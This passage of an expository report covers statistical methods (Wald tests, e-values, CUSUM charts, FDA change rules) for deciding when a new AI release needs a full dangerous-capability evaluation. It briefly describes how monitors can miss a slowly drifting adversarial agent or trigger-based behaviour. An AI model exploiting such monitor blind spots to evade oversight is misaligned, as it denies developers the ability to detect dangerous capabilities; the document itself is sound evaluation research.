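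In one simulation, the researchers deliberately tried to cause bio-creep. Each proposed version was 2.5 points worse on one measure and 1.25 points better on the other, and the two measures took turns. Each measure therefore lost a net 1.25 points over every two updates. In another, the proposed versions improved for 15 rounds and then alternated between ten rounds of decline and ten of improvement. The table gives averages over 50 repetitions, and the number of approved versions includes the original:

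| Each update is compared with | Versions approved, steady decline | Final sensitivity, steady decline | Versions approved, rise and fall | Final sensitivity, rise and fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (no updates allowed) | 1.0 | 78.8% | 1.0 | 69.7% |
| The original version | 2.2 | 77.9% | 43.4 | 74.9% |
| The latest approved version | 9.9 | 71.5% | 3.7 | 80.1% |
| Every approved version | 2.0 | 77.8% | 2.9 | 79.9% |

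When the updates got steadily worse, comparing each one with the latest approved version let sensitivity fall by 7.3 points, more than the 5 points the rule allowed any single update to lose. Specificity fell by a similar amount. Comparing with the original version almost entirely prevented the decline.

In the rise-and-fall simulation, the original version was the worst reference. It was so weak that later versions could lose much of their improvement and still beat it, and the policy approved 43 versions of widely varying quality. This problem matters less for dangerous capabilities. If a model's ability falls after a full evaluation and then returns to its old level, a comparison with the fully evaluated model won't flag the rise, but the developer has already assessed that level. The problem remains for individual skills, because the later model may be good at different tasks from the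 one that was evaluated.

Comparing each update with every approved version worked well in both cases. The policy in the table runs these comparisons from the oldest version to the newest and rejects the update at the first failure. It also limits the expected number of bad approvals over a period. However, it took longer to approve good updates, which slightly lowered sensitivity. When every proposed version was 4 points better than the latest approved one, average sensitivity over the whole simulation was 75.3% under this policy and 77.1% under the comparison with the latest version.

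Feng and colleagues mostly assumed that the patients stayed the same over time. In a simulation where conditions changed and different versions were best at different times, the cautious policy ended with a sensitivity of 63.3%, compared with 77.3% for software that never changed. A follow-up paper, *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020), says that such policies control errors only if the data keep coming from the same source under the same conditions. For AI evaluations, the equivalent is keeping the tasks, harness and grader fixed.

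Feng and colleagues also acknowledged that their cautious policies could not control errors indefinitely without greatly reducing the software's average performance over time. As one possible solution, they suggested that experts carry out a comprehensive analysis every couple of years, with automatic checks in between. AI developers combine full and screening evaluations in a similar way, but a couple of years between full evaluations would be far too long for models that change every two months.

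### How US device rules treat cumulative changes

Manufacturers of many medical devices must obtain clearance from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before selling them, through a submission called a 510(k). They need a new clearance for any change that could significantly affect the device's safety or effectiveness. For a series of small changes, the FDA's *Deciding When to Submit a 510(k) for a Software Change* (2017) recommends comparing each modified device with the most recently cleared version, however many updates have come since. Once the combined changes could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, the manufacturer should submit a new 510(k). Until then, it must document each change.

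The cleared device plays the same role as the last fully evaluated AI model. The guidance is not legally binding, though the underlying regulation is, and three of its other principles would also suit AI releases:

- A manufacturer that makes several changes at once should assess them both separately and together.
- A significant effect counts whether it is positive or negative, so an improvement can also require a new submission.
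- If the manufacturer's risk assessment shows that a change could significantly affect safety, it must make a new submission even if routine tests find nothing unexpected.

Under the last of these principles, a developer with reason to expect a dangerous new ability, for example because the model had extra training in biology, would run a full evaluation regardless of the screening test results.

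The FDA has since created an alternative for devices that use AI. Under *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), a manufacturer can submit a plan that describes future changes, how it will develop and test them, and what effects they may have. If the FDA accepts the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new submission for each one. This works best for narrow software with a known purpose, such as a program that detects strokes in brain scans. Developers of general-purpose models would find such a plan much harder to write, because they often do not know before training which abilities will improve.

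## Testing in sequence without inflating false alarms

In the comparisons described so far, the developer decides in advance how many tasks to run and analyses the results once. But agent tasks are slow and expensive, and their results arrive a few at a time, so the developer may want to check them along the way and stop when the answer looks clear. Doing this with an ordinary significance test causes too many false alarms. Sequential tests allow for repeated checks, and some need much less data on average.

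### Why repeated looks cause false alarms

Suppose an analyst compares two identical models on the same test, checks for a significant difference at the 5% level after each fifth of the tasks, and stops at the first significant result. The chance of a false alarm is then about 14%. Random variation can produce a significant difference at any check, and an analyst who stops there won't see whether it shrinks with more tasks. Five independent tests would give a 23% chance, but the rate is lower here because the checks share much of their data.

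Each additional look at the data raises the chance of a false alarm. The James Lind Library's *Long overdue recognition of Klim McPherson's 1974 article on sequential analysis* describes McPherson's calculation that ten looks at a clinical trial raise the false-alarm rate from 5% to nearly 20%. A false alarm becomes certain if the looks continue indefinitely.

Khosravi and Huo (2026), in *Rank Confidence Sequences*, simulated a leaderboard of six equally good models that answered 2,000 questions, and checked the ranking 200 times along the way. They used standard tests at the 5% level, corrected for comparing many pairs of models. McNemar's test wrongly ranked one model above another at some point in 30% of simulations, and a z-score test did so in 51%. When the ranking was checked only once, at a planned point, both error rates were below 4%.

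### One comparison or many releases

Within one evaluation, every task adds evidence about the difference between the same two models. Each new release requires a new comparison, with its own chance of a false alarm. If ten releases were no better than the reference model and the developer tested each independently at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm would be about 40%.

The developer could allow a false-alarm rate of only 0.5% per release, but would then miss more real gains. It may be better to accept more false alarms. At 5% per release, they would occur about once every twenty releases, which is almost three years at OpenAI's pace, and each would lead to one unnecessary full evaluation.

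Simply adding up the evidence over all releases does not work well either. If the first five releases bring no change, their results count against a change and delay detection of a jump in the sixth. CUSUM charts, which the next section explains, are designed for a change that starts at an unknown time. The methods below are for a single comparison of two models.

### Wald's test on discordant tasks

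In 1945 Abraham Wald published the sequential probability ratio test, which compares two specific hypotheses after every result. In a paired comparison of two models, only the discordant tasks matter, meaning those that one model passes and the other fails, as in McNemar's test. A discordant task is a win if the new release passes it and a loss if the reference model does. For example, the two hypotheses could be that the new release wins 50% of discordant tasks (no change) or 70% (a meaningful gain).

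A win is 0.7/0.5 = 1.4 times as likely under the second hypothesis as under the first, and a loss is 0.3/0.5 = 0.6 times as likely. The product of these factors is the likelihood ratio. It is easier to add their logarithms, so each win adds 0.336 to a running total and each loss subtracts 0.511. For 5% false alarms and 20% misses, Wald's limits are:

upper limit = ln((1 − 0.20)/0.05) = 2.77

lower limit = ln(0.20/(1 − 0.05)) = −1.56

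The analyst raises an alarm if the total reaches 2.77, accepts that there is no meaningful gain if it falls to −1.56, and otherwise runs more tasks. Two invented comparisons show how this works:

| Discordant tasks so far | First comparison (wins–losses) | Total | Second comparison (wins–losses) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4–1 | 0.84 | 3–2 | −0.01 |
| 10 | 8–2 | 1.67 | 5–5 | −0.87 |
| 14 | 12–2 | 3.02, alarm | 7–7 | −1.22 |
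| 15 | – | – | 7–8 | −1.73, no meaningful gain |

Wald's approximate formulas put the test's average length at 15 discordant tasks if nothing has changed and 23 if the new release wins 70% of them. A fixed-size test with the same error rates needs 37. By the Wald–Wolfowitz theorem, no other test with these error rates has a lower average under either hypothesis.

*AgentAssay* (2026) applies Wald's test to agents to check whether they have become worse. In its example, the test decides whether the pass rate is still 90% or has fallen to 80%, allowing 5% false alarms and 10% misses. A test with a fixed number of attempts needs about 109, while Wald's formulas give an average of about 54, whichever pass rate is true.

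Small gains remain hard to detect despite these savings. In the worked example, 22% of tasks are discordant, so a win rate of 70% means a gain of 8.8 points. A gain of 2 points corresponds to a win rate of only about 55%. At that rate, the running total tends to fall, and the test would miss the gain about seven times in eight. A test designed around a 2-point gain would need 1,500 to 2,100 tasks on average, but the evaluation has only 250.

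A developer who worries more about missed gains than false alarms can swap the two error rates. With 20% false alarms and 5% misses, the limits become 1.56 and −2.77. The analyst then raises an alarm on weaker evidence and needs stronger evidence to clear a release.

### Spending a budget of false alarms

Wald's test checks the total after every discordant task. When evaluators run tasks in large batches, as they often do, a group-sequential design works better. The developer plans a few looks at the results and uses a significance level stricter than 5% at each, so that the chance of a false alarm over the whole test stays at 5%. McPherson calculated that ten looks require a level of 1.07% at each.

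Two designs from clinical trials divide the budget differently. Stuart Pocock's uses the same level at every look. Peter O'Brien and Thomas Fleming's is very strict at first and almost an ordinary test at the end:

| Look | No correction | Pocock | O'Brien–Fleming |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 1.6% | 0.0005% |
| 2 | 5% | 1.6% | 0.13% |
| 3 | 5% | 1.6% | 0.8% |
| 4 | 5% | 1.6% | 2.3% |
| 5 | 5% | 1.6% | 4.1% |
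| Chance of any false alarm | 14% | 5% | 5% |

Pocock's design stops sooner when the difference is large. O'Brien and Fleming's design loses less power at the final look, which suits minor releases because their small gains are unlikely to be clear earlier.

*Stop Guessing When to Stop Testing* (Arviv, Greenewald and colleagues, 2026) applied Pocock's approach to public results from models that interpret images, comparing 1,000 pairs drawn from the top 50 models. When two models differed by more than 2 points, the design usually needed at most 40% of the benchmark's roughly 14,400 questions. When they differed by less than 1.2 points, it typically used all of them. Even 40% of the benchmark is almost 5,800 questions, far more than most agent evaluations contain.

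The researchers also tested a simpler shortcut, a fixed sample of 1,200 questions, which separated only 55% of the pairs, compared with 76% for the sequential design. In another experiment, they tested whether a new model was at least 2 points better than the current one, and stopped early if that gain became unlikely. The test used 63% of the questions on average.

### Evidence that stays valid whenever testing stops

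Group-sequential designs usually require the developer to decide, before seeing any data, when to check the results, or at least how to divide the allowed false-alarm probability among the checks. An e-value removes this requirement. It is a measure of evidence that is never negative and averages at most 1 if nothing has changed.

The likelihood ratio in Wald's test is an e-value. It behaves like the money of a gambler who starts with $1 and, on each discordant task, bets 40% of their current money that the new release will win. A win multiplies the money by 1.4 and a loss by 0.6. If the models are equally able, wins and losses are equally likely, so the average factor is (1.4 + 0.6)/2 = 1. The game is then fair, and no rule for when to stop playing can raise the gambler's expected money above $1.

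Suppose the gambler starts with $1 and plans to stop on reaching $20. If the chance of getting there were more than 5%, they would end with more than $1 on average, which is impossible in a fair game. An analyst who raises an alarm when the likelihood ratio reaches 20 therefore has at most a 5% chance of a false alarm, however often they look and whenever they stop. They can also add tasks later if the result is unclear.

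Wald's upper limit of 2.77 corresponds to a likelihood ratio of 16. The limit can be this low because the test also ends at the lower limit. If the analyst ignored the lower limit and kept testing, an alarm at 16 would allow a false-alarm rate of up to 1 in 16, or 6.25%.

This freedom costs data. The table shows roughly how many tasks each method would take on average in the worked example, if enough tasks were available:

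| Method | No gain, test designed for 8.8 points | Gain of 8.8 points | No gain, test designed for 2 points | Gain of 2 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed size | 170 | 170 | 3,400 | 3,400 |
| Wald's test | 70 | 105 | 1,500 | 2,100 |
| E-value, alarm at 20 | No early stop | 165 | No early stop | 3,300 |

The first two methods miss a fifth of real gains of the stated size. The e-value would eventually detect all of them, but the developer may run out of tasks first.

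The gambler's best stake depends on how much better the new release is. Staking 40% on a release that wins 55% of discordant tasks loses money in the long run, even though the release is better. The best stake for that win rate is about 9%. Because nobody knows the true rate in advance, Khosravi and Huo average the money of five gamblers who stake 3%, 6%, 12%, 25% and 50%. This average is also an e-value. In their simulation of six equal models and 200 looks, the method had an error rate of 1.6%.

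A confidence sequence extends the idea from answering a yes-or-no question to estimating the size of the gain. For every possible size, an imaginary gambler bets against that value, and the analyst keeps the values whose gamblers have not reached $20. These values form an interval that the analyst can update after every task. The chance that the interval contains the true gain at every update is at least 95%. A developer who wants to show that a gain is below 5 points could stop as soon as the upper end falls below 5. The interval is wider than an ordinary one calculated from the same data.

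### Stopping at a chosen precision

The UK AI Security Institute's early-stopping software, optstop, instead stops when the interval around a model's score is narrow enough, whether or not a difference is significant. Pilditch (2026), in *Knowing When to Stop*, checked this rule on nine evaluations with about 200 questions and ten runs each. Stopping early would have removed 57% to 97% of the attempts, and scores from the shortened evaluations differed from the full scores by 0.6 points on average.

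The largest difference was 2.2 points, which is well within the 5-point interval width that Pilditch had chosen but larger than the gain in the worked example. A developer looking for small gains would therefore need a narrower interval and would save less. When a model succeeds in fewer than 1% of attempts, the software treats the interval as five times wider than it is. This leaves more time for a rare success to appear, which is a useful precaution when testing for dangerous capabilities.

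### Using the records of earlier models

A developer testing a new release usually knows how earlier models did on each task. Hsu and Shekhar (2026), in *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models*, use such records to predict the new model's chance of answering each question correctly. The method uses these predictions to help choose the next question and updates them after every answer.

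In one version of the method, each answer gives an estimate of the overall score:

estimate = average prediction + (result − prediction) / (N × q)

Here the result is 1 or 0, N is the number of questions and q is the probability of choosing that question. Dividing by q corrects for asking some questions more often than others, so the estimate is right on average even when the predictions are poor. Poor predictions only make the confidence sequence narrow more slowly.

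This preliminary study's results are modest. All of its experiments used synthetic data, and choosing questions uniformly at random often worked as well as the more elaborate rules. Progress was slower when the new model differed more from the earlier ones. A minor release should resemble its predecessors, so its developer should be able to make good use of old records. However, the predictions will be worst where the release has gained a new ability, which is what a safety evaluation is meant to detect.

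### An audit for shifts in behaviour

Richter, He and colleagues (2025), in *An Auditing Test to Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models*, turned the betting method into a test of whether a model still behaves like an approved version. It works through an ordinary connection to the model, so an outside auditor could use it:

1. The auditor sends the same prompt to the approved model and the current one.
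2. A scoring program rates both answers from 0 to 1, for example for toxicity.
3. A small neural network, trained on the earlier scores, bets on how the two models' scores will differ.
4. The auditor updates the network's winnings and raises an alarm if they reach 20 times the starting stake.

A tolerance parameter, ε, sets how much change the auditor will accept. After each prompt, the auditor divides the network's winnings by exp(ε), so they can grow only if the models differ by more than the tolerance. With an ε of 0.0072, this division removes about half of the winnings over 100 prompts.

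The researchers chose ε by measuring how much harmless changes moved the scores. For toxicity, one value was 0.0038, the difference caused by changing the same model's sampling settings. For translation, it was 0.0072, the difference caused by adding a few examples to the prompt. With ε set to 0.0072, the test told Llama 3 from Aya 23, a multilingual model, after about 100 prompts in nearly all of 32 trials. But that was a large change, with the average translation score rising from 0.17 to 0.30.

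The test needed more data to detect smaller changes. The researchers partly undid the safety training of three models, then used the test with no tolerance to compare the altered versions with the originals. It detected almost 80% of the versions closest to the original Llama 3 within 2,000 prompts. The false-alarm rate stayed below 5% when nothing had changed. When the true change was close to the tolerance, the rate exceeded 5% in two cases, with 3 false alarms in 24 trials, possibly because the researchers could only estimate the size of the true change.

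For a dangerous capability, the developer should base the tolerance on the model's distance from the danger threshold, as with the margin in an equivalence test, rather than on harmless variation. A gain no larger than the effect of a better prompt may still take a model over that threshold. The researchers also warn that the test is not designed for highly isolated changes, such as behaviour that changes only when a prompt contains a hidden trigger.

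### When results depend on one another

Betting is fair only if earlier results don't help predict the next one when nothing has changed. Xie (2026), in *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models*, argues that this independence is hard to justify for models in use. Each prompt may depend on earlier answers, users adapt, tools feed results back to the model, and updates change its behaviour. Xie recommends treating a whole interaction as the unit of analysis and using guarantees that hold when results are dependent.

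Resetting the model between tasks avoids some of these problems, but related tasks and faulty servers can still link the results. Suppose discordant tasks come in groups of five that the new release either wins or loses together. Each group then multiplies the gambler's money by 1.4⁵ = 5.4 or by 0.6⁵ = 0.08. For two equally able models, the average multiplier is 2.7 instead of 1, so the game is no longer fair. The new release would win the first two groups a quarter of the time, taking the gambler's money to $29.

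The remedy is to place one bet per group. *Martingale Doppelgänger-Eval* (2026), a test of how well models read price charts, bets on the average score of each independent episode. *Anytime-Valid LLM Leaderboards via Benchmark-weighted and Block-Factorized e-Processes* (2026) uses a larger unit, treating each complete rerun of a benchmark as one. Both approaches leave the analyst with fewer units, which reduces the savings.

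Running the tasks in random order also helps. For a fixed set of tasks with one recorded result each, Khosravi and Huo need no other assumption, even if the tasks are related. But the guarantee then applies only to the scores on those tasks, not to other tasks of the same kind.

### What early stopping leaves out

Stopping at an alarm exaggerates the estimated gain, because a lucky run reaches the limit sooner. In the first comparison above, the release won 12 of 14 discordant tasks, or 86%. At that rate, the gain in the worked example would be about 16 points, but a release with a true gain of 8.8 points could easily produce the same run. The developer should therefore use a confidence sequence to judge how close the model is to a threshold.

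Stopping early to clear a release is more dangerous. The second comparison ended after 15 discordant tasks, which would take only about 70 of the 250 tasks. It would have missed a new ability that showed up on a handful of the other 180. It is safer to stop early only for an alarm, and to clear a release only after running every task. With the e-value's limit of 20, this keeps the false-alarm rate at or below 5%.

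Sequential testing can also take longer. A developer with enough computers can run all 250 tasks at once, while a sequential test has to wait for each batch to finish before starting the next. *Are We Testing Too Much?* (Ling, Lin and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 119 papers on cheaper evaluation, lists this delay among the main risks. When releases are only weeks apart, a few extra days may matter more than the cost of computing.

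None of these methods can correct for tasks that do not represent the real danger. If a set of hacking challenges has no tasks on writing new attacks, it cannot measure a gain in that skill, whatever rule the developer uses to stop testing. The guarantees also do not cover leaked answers or changes to the harness, and a sequential test may just raise the resulting false alarm sooner.

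## Adding up small shifts across releases with CUSUM charts

A sequential test speeds up a single comparison between two models, but over a series of releases, ability can start to rise at any time. Factories have the same problem with machines that drift out of adjustment. In 1954 the statistician E. S. Page published a solution, the cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart.

### Page's running total

Each release supplies one reading, z, which is its measured gain over the reference model divided by the standard error of that gain. After release t, the analyst updates a running total:

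S_t = max(0, S_(t−1) + z_t − k)

The total starts at 0, and the analyst raises an alarm when it reaches a limit, h.

The chart subtracts the allowance, k, from every reading before adding it to the total. If the model has not changed, the readings average zero, so subtracting k keeps pulling the total back to 0. The total cannot go below 0, so a run of weak releases doesn't build up a deficit that a later gain would have to overcome. A lasting gain of more than k standard errors makes the total climb. *Statistical Process Control* (Bourazas, 2026) explains that the best k for detecting a jump of a given size is half that size, so the common default of 0.5 suits a jump of one standard error. A higher limit, h, means that an alarm requires more evidence.

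In the worked example, each release truly gains 2 points. Suppose the developer compares every release with the same reference model, and each difference has a standard error of 3 points. With k = 0.5, h = 4 and no noise, the total grows like this:

| Release | True gain over the reference model | z | z − k | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2 points | 0.67 | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| Second | 4 points | 1.33 | 0.83 | 1.00 |
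| Third | 6 points | 2.00 | 1.50 | 2.50 |
| Fourth | 8 points | 2.67 | 2.17 | 4.67, alarm |

The alarm comes when the true score is 38%, 12 points below the threshold. The last time the total was at 0 gives a rough date for the start of the rise.

### Run lengths

A CUSUM chart has no fixed end, so its false alarm rate is usually given as an average run length, the mean number of readings before an alarm. This should be long when nothing has changed and short after a real change. According to a table published by the software company SAS, a one-sided chart with k = 0.5 and h = 4 takes an average of 335 readings to give an alarm if nothing has changed, and 8.4 readings after a lasting jump of one standard error. A two-sided chart, which also detects falls, gives false alarms about twice as often, every 168 readings on average.

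TU Berlin's *CUSUM and Change Detection* explains that raising h lengthens the time between false alarms exponentially but the detection delay only linearly. In the SAS table, each increase of 1 in h, from 2 up to 6, roughly triples the average number of readings before a false alarm (39, 118, 335, 931 and 2,553) but adds only about two readings to the delay in detecting a jump of one standard error.

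*Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (Xie, Zou and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the trade-off between quick detection and false alarms with simulated data whose average rises by a tenth of a standard deviation at reading 500. The rise is too small to see by eye. A CUSUM with a limit of 2 detects it 60 readings later, while a limit of 1 would have caused a false alarm at reading 112.

Lorden proved in 1971 that, as false alarms become very rare, no other method has a shorter worst-case average delay than CUSUM. Moustakides showed in 1986 that this holds exactly for any false-alarm rate. But both proofs assume independent readings and a sudden, permanent change between two known distributions, and successive AI releases do not meet these conditions.

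### Judging each reading alone, or averaging recent ones

The older Shewhart chart, from the 1920s, judges each reading by itself and raises an alarm if it passes a limit. To match the CUSUM's average run of 335 readings without a change, that limit has to be about 2.75. For a lasting jump, the two charts then compare as follows:

| Lasting jump, in standard errors | Average readings to an alarm, CUSUM | Average readings to an alarm, Shewhart |
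|---|---|---|
| 0 | 335 | 335 |
| 0.5 | 27 | 82 |
| 1 | 8.4 | 25 |
| 2 | 3.3 | 4.4 |
| 3 | 2.2 | 1.7 |

CUSUM detects small jumps much faster than a Shewhart chart does, but large ones slightly more slowly. This fits another result Xie and colleagues describe, that a Shewhart chart has the best chance of catching a change at the reading where it occurs.

Without noise, the Shewhart chart in the worked example would raise an alarm at the fifth release, when z reaches 3.33, one release later than the CUSUM. With independent noise in the readings, both charts take about 4.1 releases on average, but the CUSUM is more dependable. It raises an alarm by the fifth release about 98% of the time, compared with 90% for the Shewhart chart. The difference is small because each reading already includes every gain since the reference model. Most of the benefit in this example therefore comes from keeping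 the reference fixed, and a developer who does that and applies a simple limit loses little by not using a CUSUM.

An exponentially weighted moving average lies between the two methods. The analyst updates an average, E, with a weight, λ, on the newest reading:

E_t = λz_t + (1 − λ)E_(t−1)

With λ = 0.3, the average in the worked example runs 0.20, 0.54, 0.98 and 1.48. The limit, set at 2.75 times the average's long-run standard deviation, is about 1.16, so this chart also alarms at the fourth release. The analyst has to calibrate the limit for each λ, usually by simulation. *Statistical process control via p-values* (2026) avoids this step by building charts from p-values, but these charts are cautious. In every case tested, a plain chart of p-values gave its first alarm after a lasting change sooner than the averaged versions did.

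### Limits for a handful of releases

A factory may take hundreds of readings a day. OpenAI's recent pace is one release every 52 days, which makes the usual industrial settings look strange:

| Limit (h), with k = 0.5 | Average time to a false alarm | Average time to detect a lasting 3-point gain |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 39 releases, or 5.5 years | 4.5 releases, or 8 months |
| 3 | 118 releases, or 17 years | 6.4 releases, or 11 months |
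| 4 | 335 releases, or 48 years | 8.4 releases, or 14 months |

A chart that gives one false alarm in 48 years but takes over a year to detect a real gain is of little use to a developer. With h = 2, the chart in the worked example would signal at the third release instead of the fourth. The right limit depends on the consequences of a false alarm and of a missed gain, which a later section compares.

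An average run length is also easy to misread, because even when the average is 39 releases, a false alarm can come in any of the first 38. Gandy and Kvaløy (2011), in *Guaranteed Conditional Performance of Control Charts via Bootstrap Methods*, offer an alternative measure, the probability of a false alarm within a fixed number of readings. Over ten releases with no change, this is about 2% for h = 4 and 20% for h = 2. These probabilities would be more useful than the averages to a developer who plans a full evaluation at least every ten releases.

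Manufacturers that make short batches have adapted the method similarly. *An Adaptive Upper One-Sided Cumulative Sum Control Chart with Joint Parameter Optimization* (2026) sets limits using a truncated average run length, which accounts for the batch's limited length. Another adjustment is a headstart, where the total starts above 0 so that the chart responds faster to a change that is present from the beginning. With a starting total of 2 and h = 4, the total in the worked example goes to 2.17, 3.00 and then 4.50, which triggers an alarm at the third release. A headstart also causes more false alarms early on.

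### One reference model, one shared error

The standard run lengths assume that the readings are independent. But if the developer measured the reference model only once, every later comparison includes the same error from that model's score. Lombard and Hawkins (2019) point out in *CUSUM Average Run Length* that readings that share an estimated baseline are not independent, so the usual limits are misleading unless the baseline is estimated from many hundreds of readings.

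Suppose half of the variance in each difference comes from the reference model's score, which then has a standard error of 2.1 points. About one time in six, that score will be at least 2.1 points too low. If it is 2.1 points too low, every reading rises by 0.7, which is more than the allowance of 0.5. The total then drifts upwards even if no release has improved, and the average number of releases before a false alarm falls from 335 to about 18. If the score is 2.1 points too high, the chart in the worked example alarms at the fifth release instead of the fourth.

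Gandy and Kvaløy found that error in estimating the baseline had a substantial effect even with 1,000 readings. They suggest resampling the baseline data many times to see how much the run length varies, then raising the limit until the chart has, for example, a 90% chance of meeting its target. In their simulations, this increased the detection delay only modestly. For an AI developer, the most direct remedy is to rerun the reference model with every release, as an earlier section recommended for other reasons. The comparisons then no longer share the random error from a single set of reference runs, but they still share any error from the choice of tasks, because they all use the same set.

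Lombard and Hawkins favour a self-starting chart, which compares each reading with the average of all earlier readings. This solves the statistical problem in a factory, where the process should stay level, but if a model line's ability rises steadily, the baseline rises too. In the worked example, the fifth release is 10 points above the reference model but only 6 points above the average of the five models before it. The method also needs a few warm-up readings, and ability could already have shifted during them.

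### When ability is supposed to rise

Factories use CUSUM charts to detect departures from a constant level. AI developers intend each release to be better, so a chart that tracks distance from a fixed reference will eventually trigger an alarm for almost any successful line of models. This is acceptable for a safety test, because the alarm indicates that the model has improved enough that the last full evaluation may be out of date. The developer then runs a new full evaluation, makes the model it tested the new reference, and resets the cumulative sum to 0.

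To spot an acceleration, a developer could instead chart each release's departure from a forecast. If the forecast is 2 points per release and one release gains 8, later readings will be 6 points above the forecast, a z of 2, and the total will pass 4 on the third of them. But in the worked example, where every release gains exactly the forecast amount, the readings would stay at zero while the model reached the threshold. This chart can therefore supplement a fixed reference but should not replace it.

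Letting the baseline adapt to recent data creates the same blind spot. In *Control Charts for Multi-Agent Systems*, Helm, Priebe and Duderstadt (2026) simulated five language-model agents that asked one another questions, some of which had answers that changed over time. A Shewhart-type chart with fixed limits kept raising alarms as the agents learned. Limits based on the latest 200 steps avoided these alarms. The researchers then made one agent answer with a useless stock phrase increasingly often, up to 75% of the time. The adaptive chart caught this change when it happened over 10 steps. When the change was spread over 800 steps, the limits moved with it and the system stayed mostly within them.

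Helm and colleagues conjecture that every monitor faces a trade-off between flagging legitimate learning, as a fixed baseline does, and missing a slow adversary, as an adaptive baseline does. The trade-off matters less for dangerous capabilities, because a developer needs to know about any gain, legitimate or not. An adaptive baseline also misses ordinary progress made in small steps.

### A CUSUM of release-to-release differences

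It might seem natural to add up the gains between neighbouring releases instead. If the developer uses the raw differences and sets k to 0, the result is very simple. The differences up to release t add up to the current score minus the original one. A CUSUM with no allowance equals its plain sum minus the lowest value that sum has reached, so:

S_t = current score − lowest score so far

For scores of 30, 31, 29, 33 and 34, the differences are +1, −2, +4 and +1. The running total, which resets to zero whenever it would go negative, is 1, 0, 4 and 5. These totals equal each score's distance from the lowest score up to that point, so the weakest model so far effectively serves as the reference.

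That choice exaggerates progress, because the lowest of several noisy scores is usually low partly by chance. If ten equally able models had independent errors of 3 points, the lowest score would be about 4.6 points below their true level on average. The identity also holds only if each score has the same value in both differences that include it. If the developer measures both models again for each comparison, the errors accumulate instead of canceling.

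An allowance above 0 causes a worse problem. With a standard error of 3 points, a gain of 2 points between consecutive releases gives a z of 0.67, and subtracting an allowance of 0.5 leaves 0.17. Without noise, the total would take 24 releases to reach the threshold of 4, and the model's true score would by then be 78%. With a fixed reference, the same settings took four releases.

Published scores show how small steps can add up, though not for dangerous capabilities. In *The Moving Target*, Fan, Li and colleagues (2026) tested three successive versions of each of four open model lines on five benchmarks of truthfulness, fairness and safety. On one fairness test, the first three versions of Mistral's 7B model scored 49.7%, 56.2% and 61.3%. If each score is treated as coming from 200 independent answers, the two steps have z values of only 1.3 and 1.0. Measured against the first version,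 however, the third has a z value of 2.35, and a CUSUM with k = 0.5 rises from 0.8 at the second version to 2.65 at the third, passing a limit of 2. This series was picked from twenty because it illustrates the point, so it is not evidence that the method works.

In the rest of the data, neighbouring versions differed by 8.0 points on average, 3.6 times as much as in the researchers' no-change simulation, and 47.5% of the changes were falls. Some of the updates also moved to a larger model. A chart designed for a steady 2-point rise would fit tests like these badly.

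### Allowing for a tolerated gain

A chart designed to detect any change, however small, will eventually find one. *Monitoring Time Series for Relevant Changes* (Bastian, Kutta and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with the blood glucose of a volunteer with diabetes, measured about every five minutes for 50 hours. An insulin pump kept dangerous levels from lasting long enough to cause harm. Four standard methods, each using 100 overnight readings as a baseline, all raised alarms before any reading had left the normal range.

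Their own method tests whether the average has moved more than a tolerated distance, Δ, from the baseline. It first divides the readings into stretches with a roughly constant average, then compares each stretch with the baseline. With Δ at 4 millimoles per litre, it raised no alarm in the whole period. An AI developer could set Δ to the largest gain that would leave the last full evaluation valid. The method requires a long baseline and several readings at each level, but each release may be at a new level and provide only one reading. Treating separate runs or groups of tasks as readings would help.

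A simpler way for a CUSUM to allow for a tolerated gain is to set k halfway between an acceptable gain and an unacceptable one. If a lasting gain of 2 points over the reference model is acceptable and one of 8 points is not, the midpoint is 5 points, so k = 5/3, or 1.67. With h = 1.5, the SAS table implies an alarm after an average of 94 releases if the gain stays at 2 points, and after 2.2 releases if it stays at 8. In the worked example, the total stays at 0 for two releases, then rises to 0.33, 1.33 and 3.00, so the alarm comes at the fifth release, 10 points below the threshold.

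With either method, a lack of alarms doesn't prove that the gain is tolerable, so a developer who wants to skip a full evaluation still needs the non-inferiority test described earlier.

Tests that use a fixed baseline and pool all later readings have a related weakness. When a change comes late, the many unchanged readings before it dilute it and delay detection. *TWIN* (Bastian and Kutta, 2025) reduces this delay by comparing the earliest readings with an equal number of the most recent ones, for many window lengths. Page's reset to 0 gives a CUSUM some of the same protection.

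### Betting on when the change began

Page's standard limits assume that the readings follow a normal distribution with a known spread. An e-detector drops this assumption by extending the e-values described in the previous section. A new gambler starts with $1 at each release and bets that ability has risen since then. If nothing has changed, no gambler can expect to make money. In one version, the analyst adds up all the gamblers' money:

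M_t = (1 + M_(t−1)) × (multiplier from release t)

If the alarm is raised when M reaches 20, the average wait for a false alarm is guaranteed to be at least 20 releases when nothing has changed, which is just under three years at OpenAI's pace. If each gambler bets on a gain of one standard error, the multiplier is exp(z − 0.5), assuming the readings are normally distributed. In the worked example, the multipliers are 1.18, 2.30 and 4.48, so M rises to 1.2, 5.0 and then 27.0, which triggers the alarm at the third release.

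A second version follows only the richest gambler and is equivalent to the CUSUM. A limit of h = 4 corresponds to e⁴, or about $55, which guarantees an average of at least 55 releases before a false alarm. The true average is 335, according to the SAS table. The guarantee is much lower because it has to hold for every distribution under which the bets are fair. A shared error in the reference model makes the bets unfair, so the e-detector does not solve that problem either.

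*Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting* (Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) adapted the approach to text and images, including data from an AI system that writes medical notes. The method learns what kind of change to bet on as the data arrive, and it estimates what a fair bet would be from examples collected before any change. About 30 examples were enough to control false alarms in their experiments, though the mathematical guarantee holds only as that number becomes large. At the same false-alarm rate, the monitors that learned detected changes faster than those that bet on a fixed kind of change. But the method is for streams of new data, and the researchers exclude tests that repeatedly ask a model the same questions, as a screening evaluation does.

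### Training checkpoints as extra readings

Developers save copies of a model, called checkpoints, throughout its training. Testing these would produce far more readings than testing releases, and could give a warning before training ends. *How Large Language Models Get Stuck* (2026) applied CUSUM and a related method to grammar test results from a series of checkpoints, to find the first one at which a model began to separate correct sentences from incorrect ones. The analysis came after training, so it did not test the method as a live alarm.

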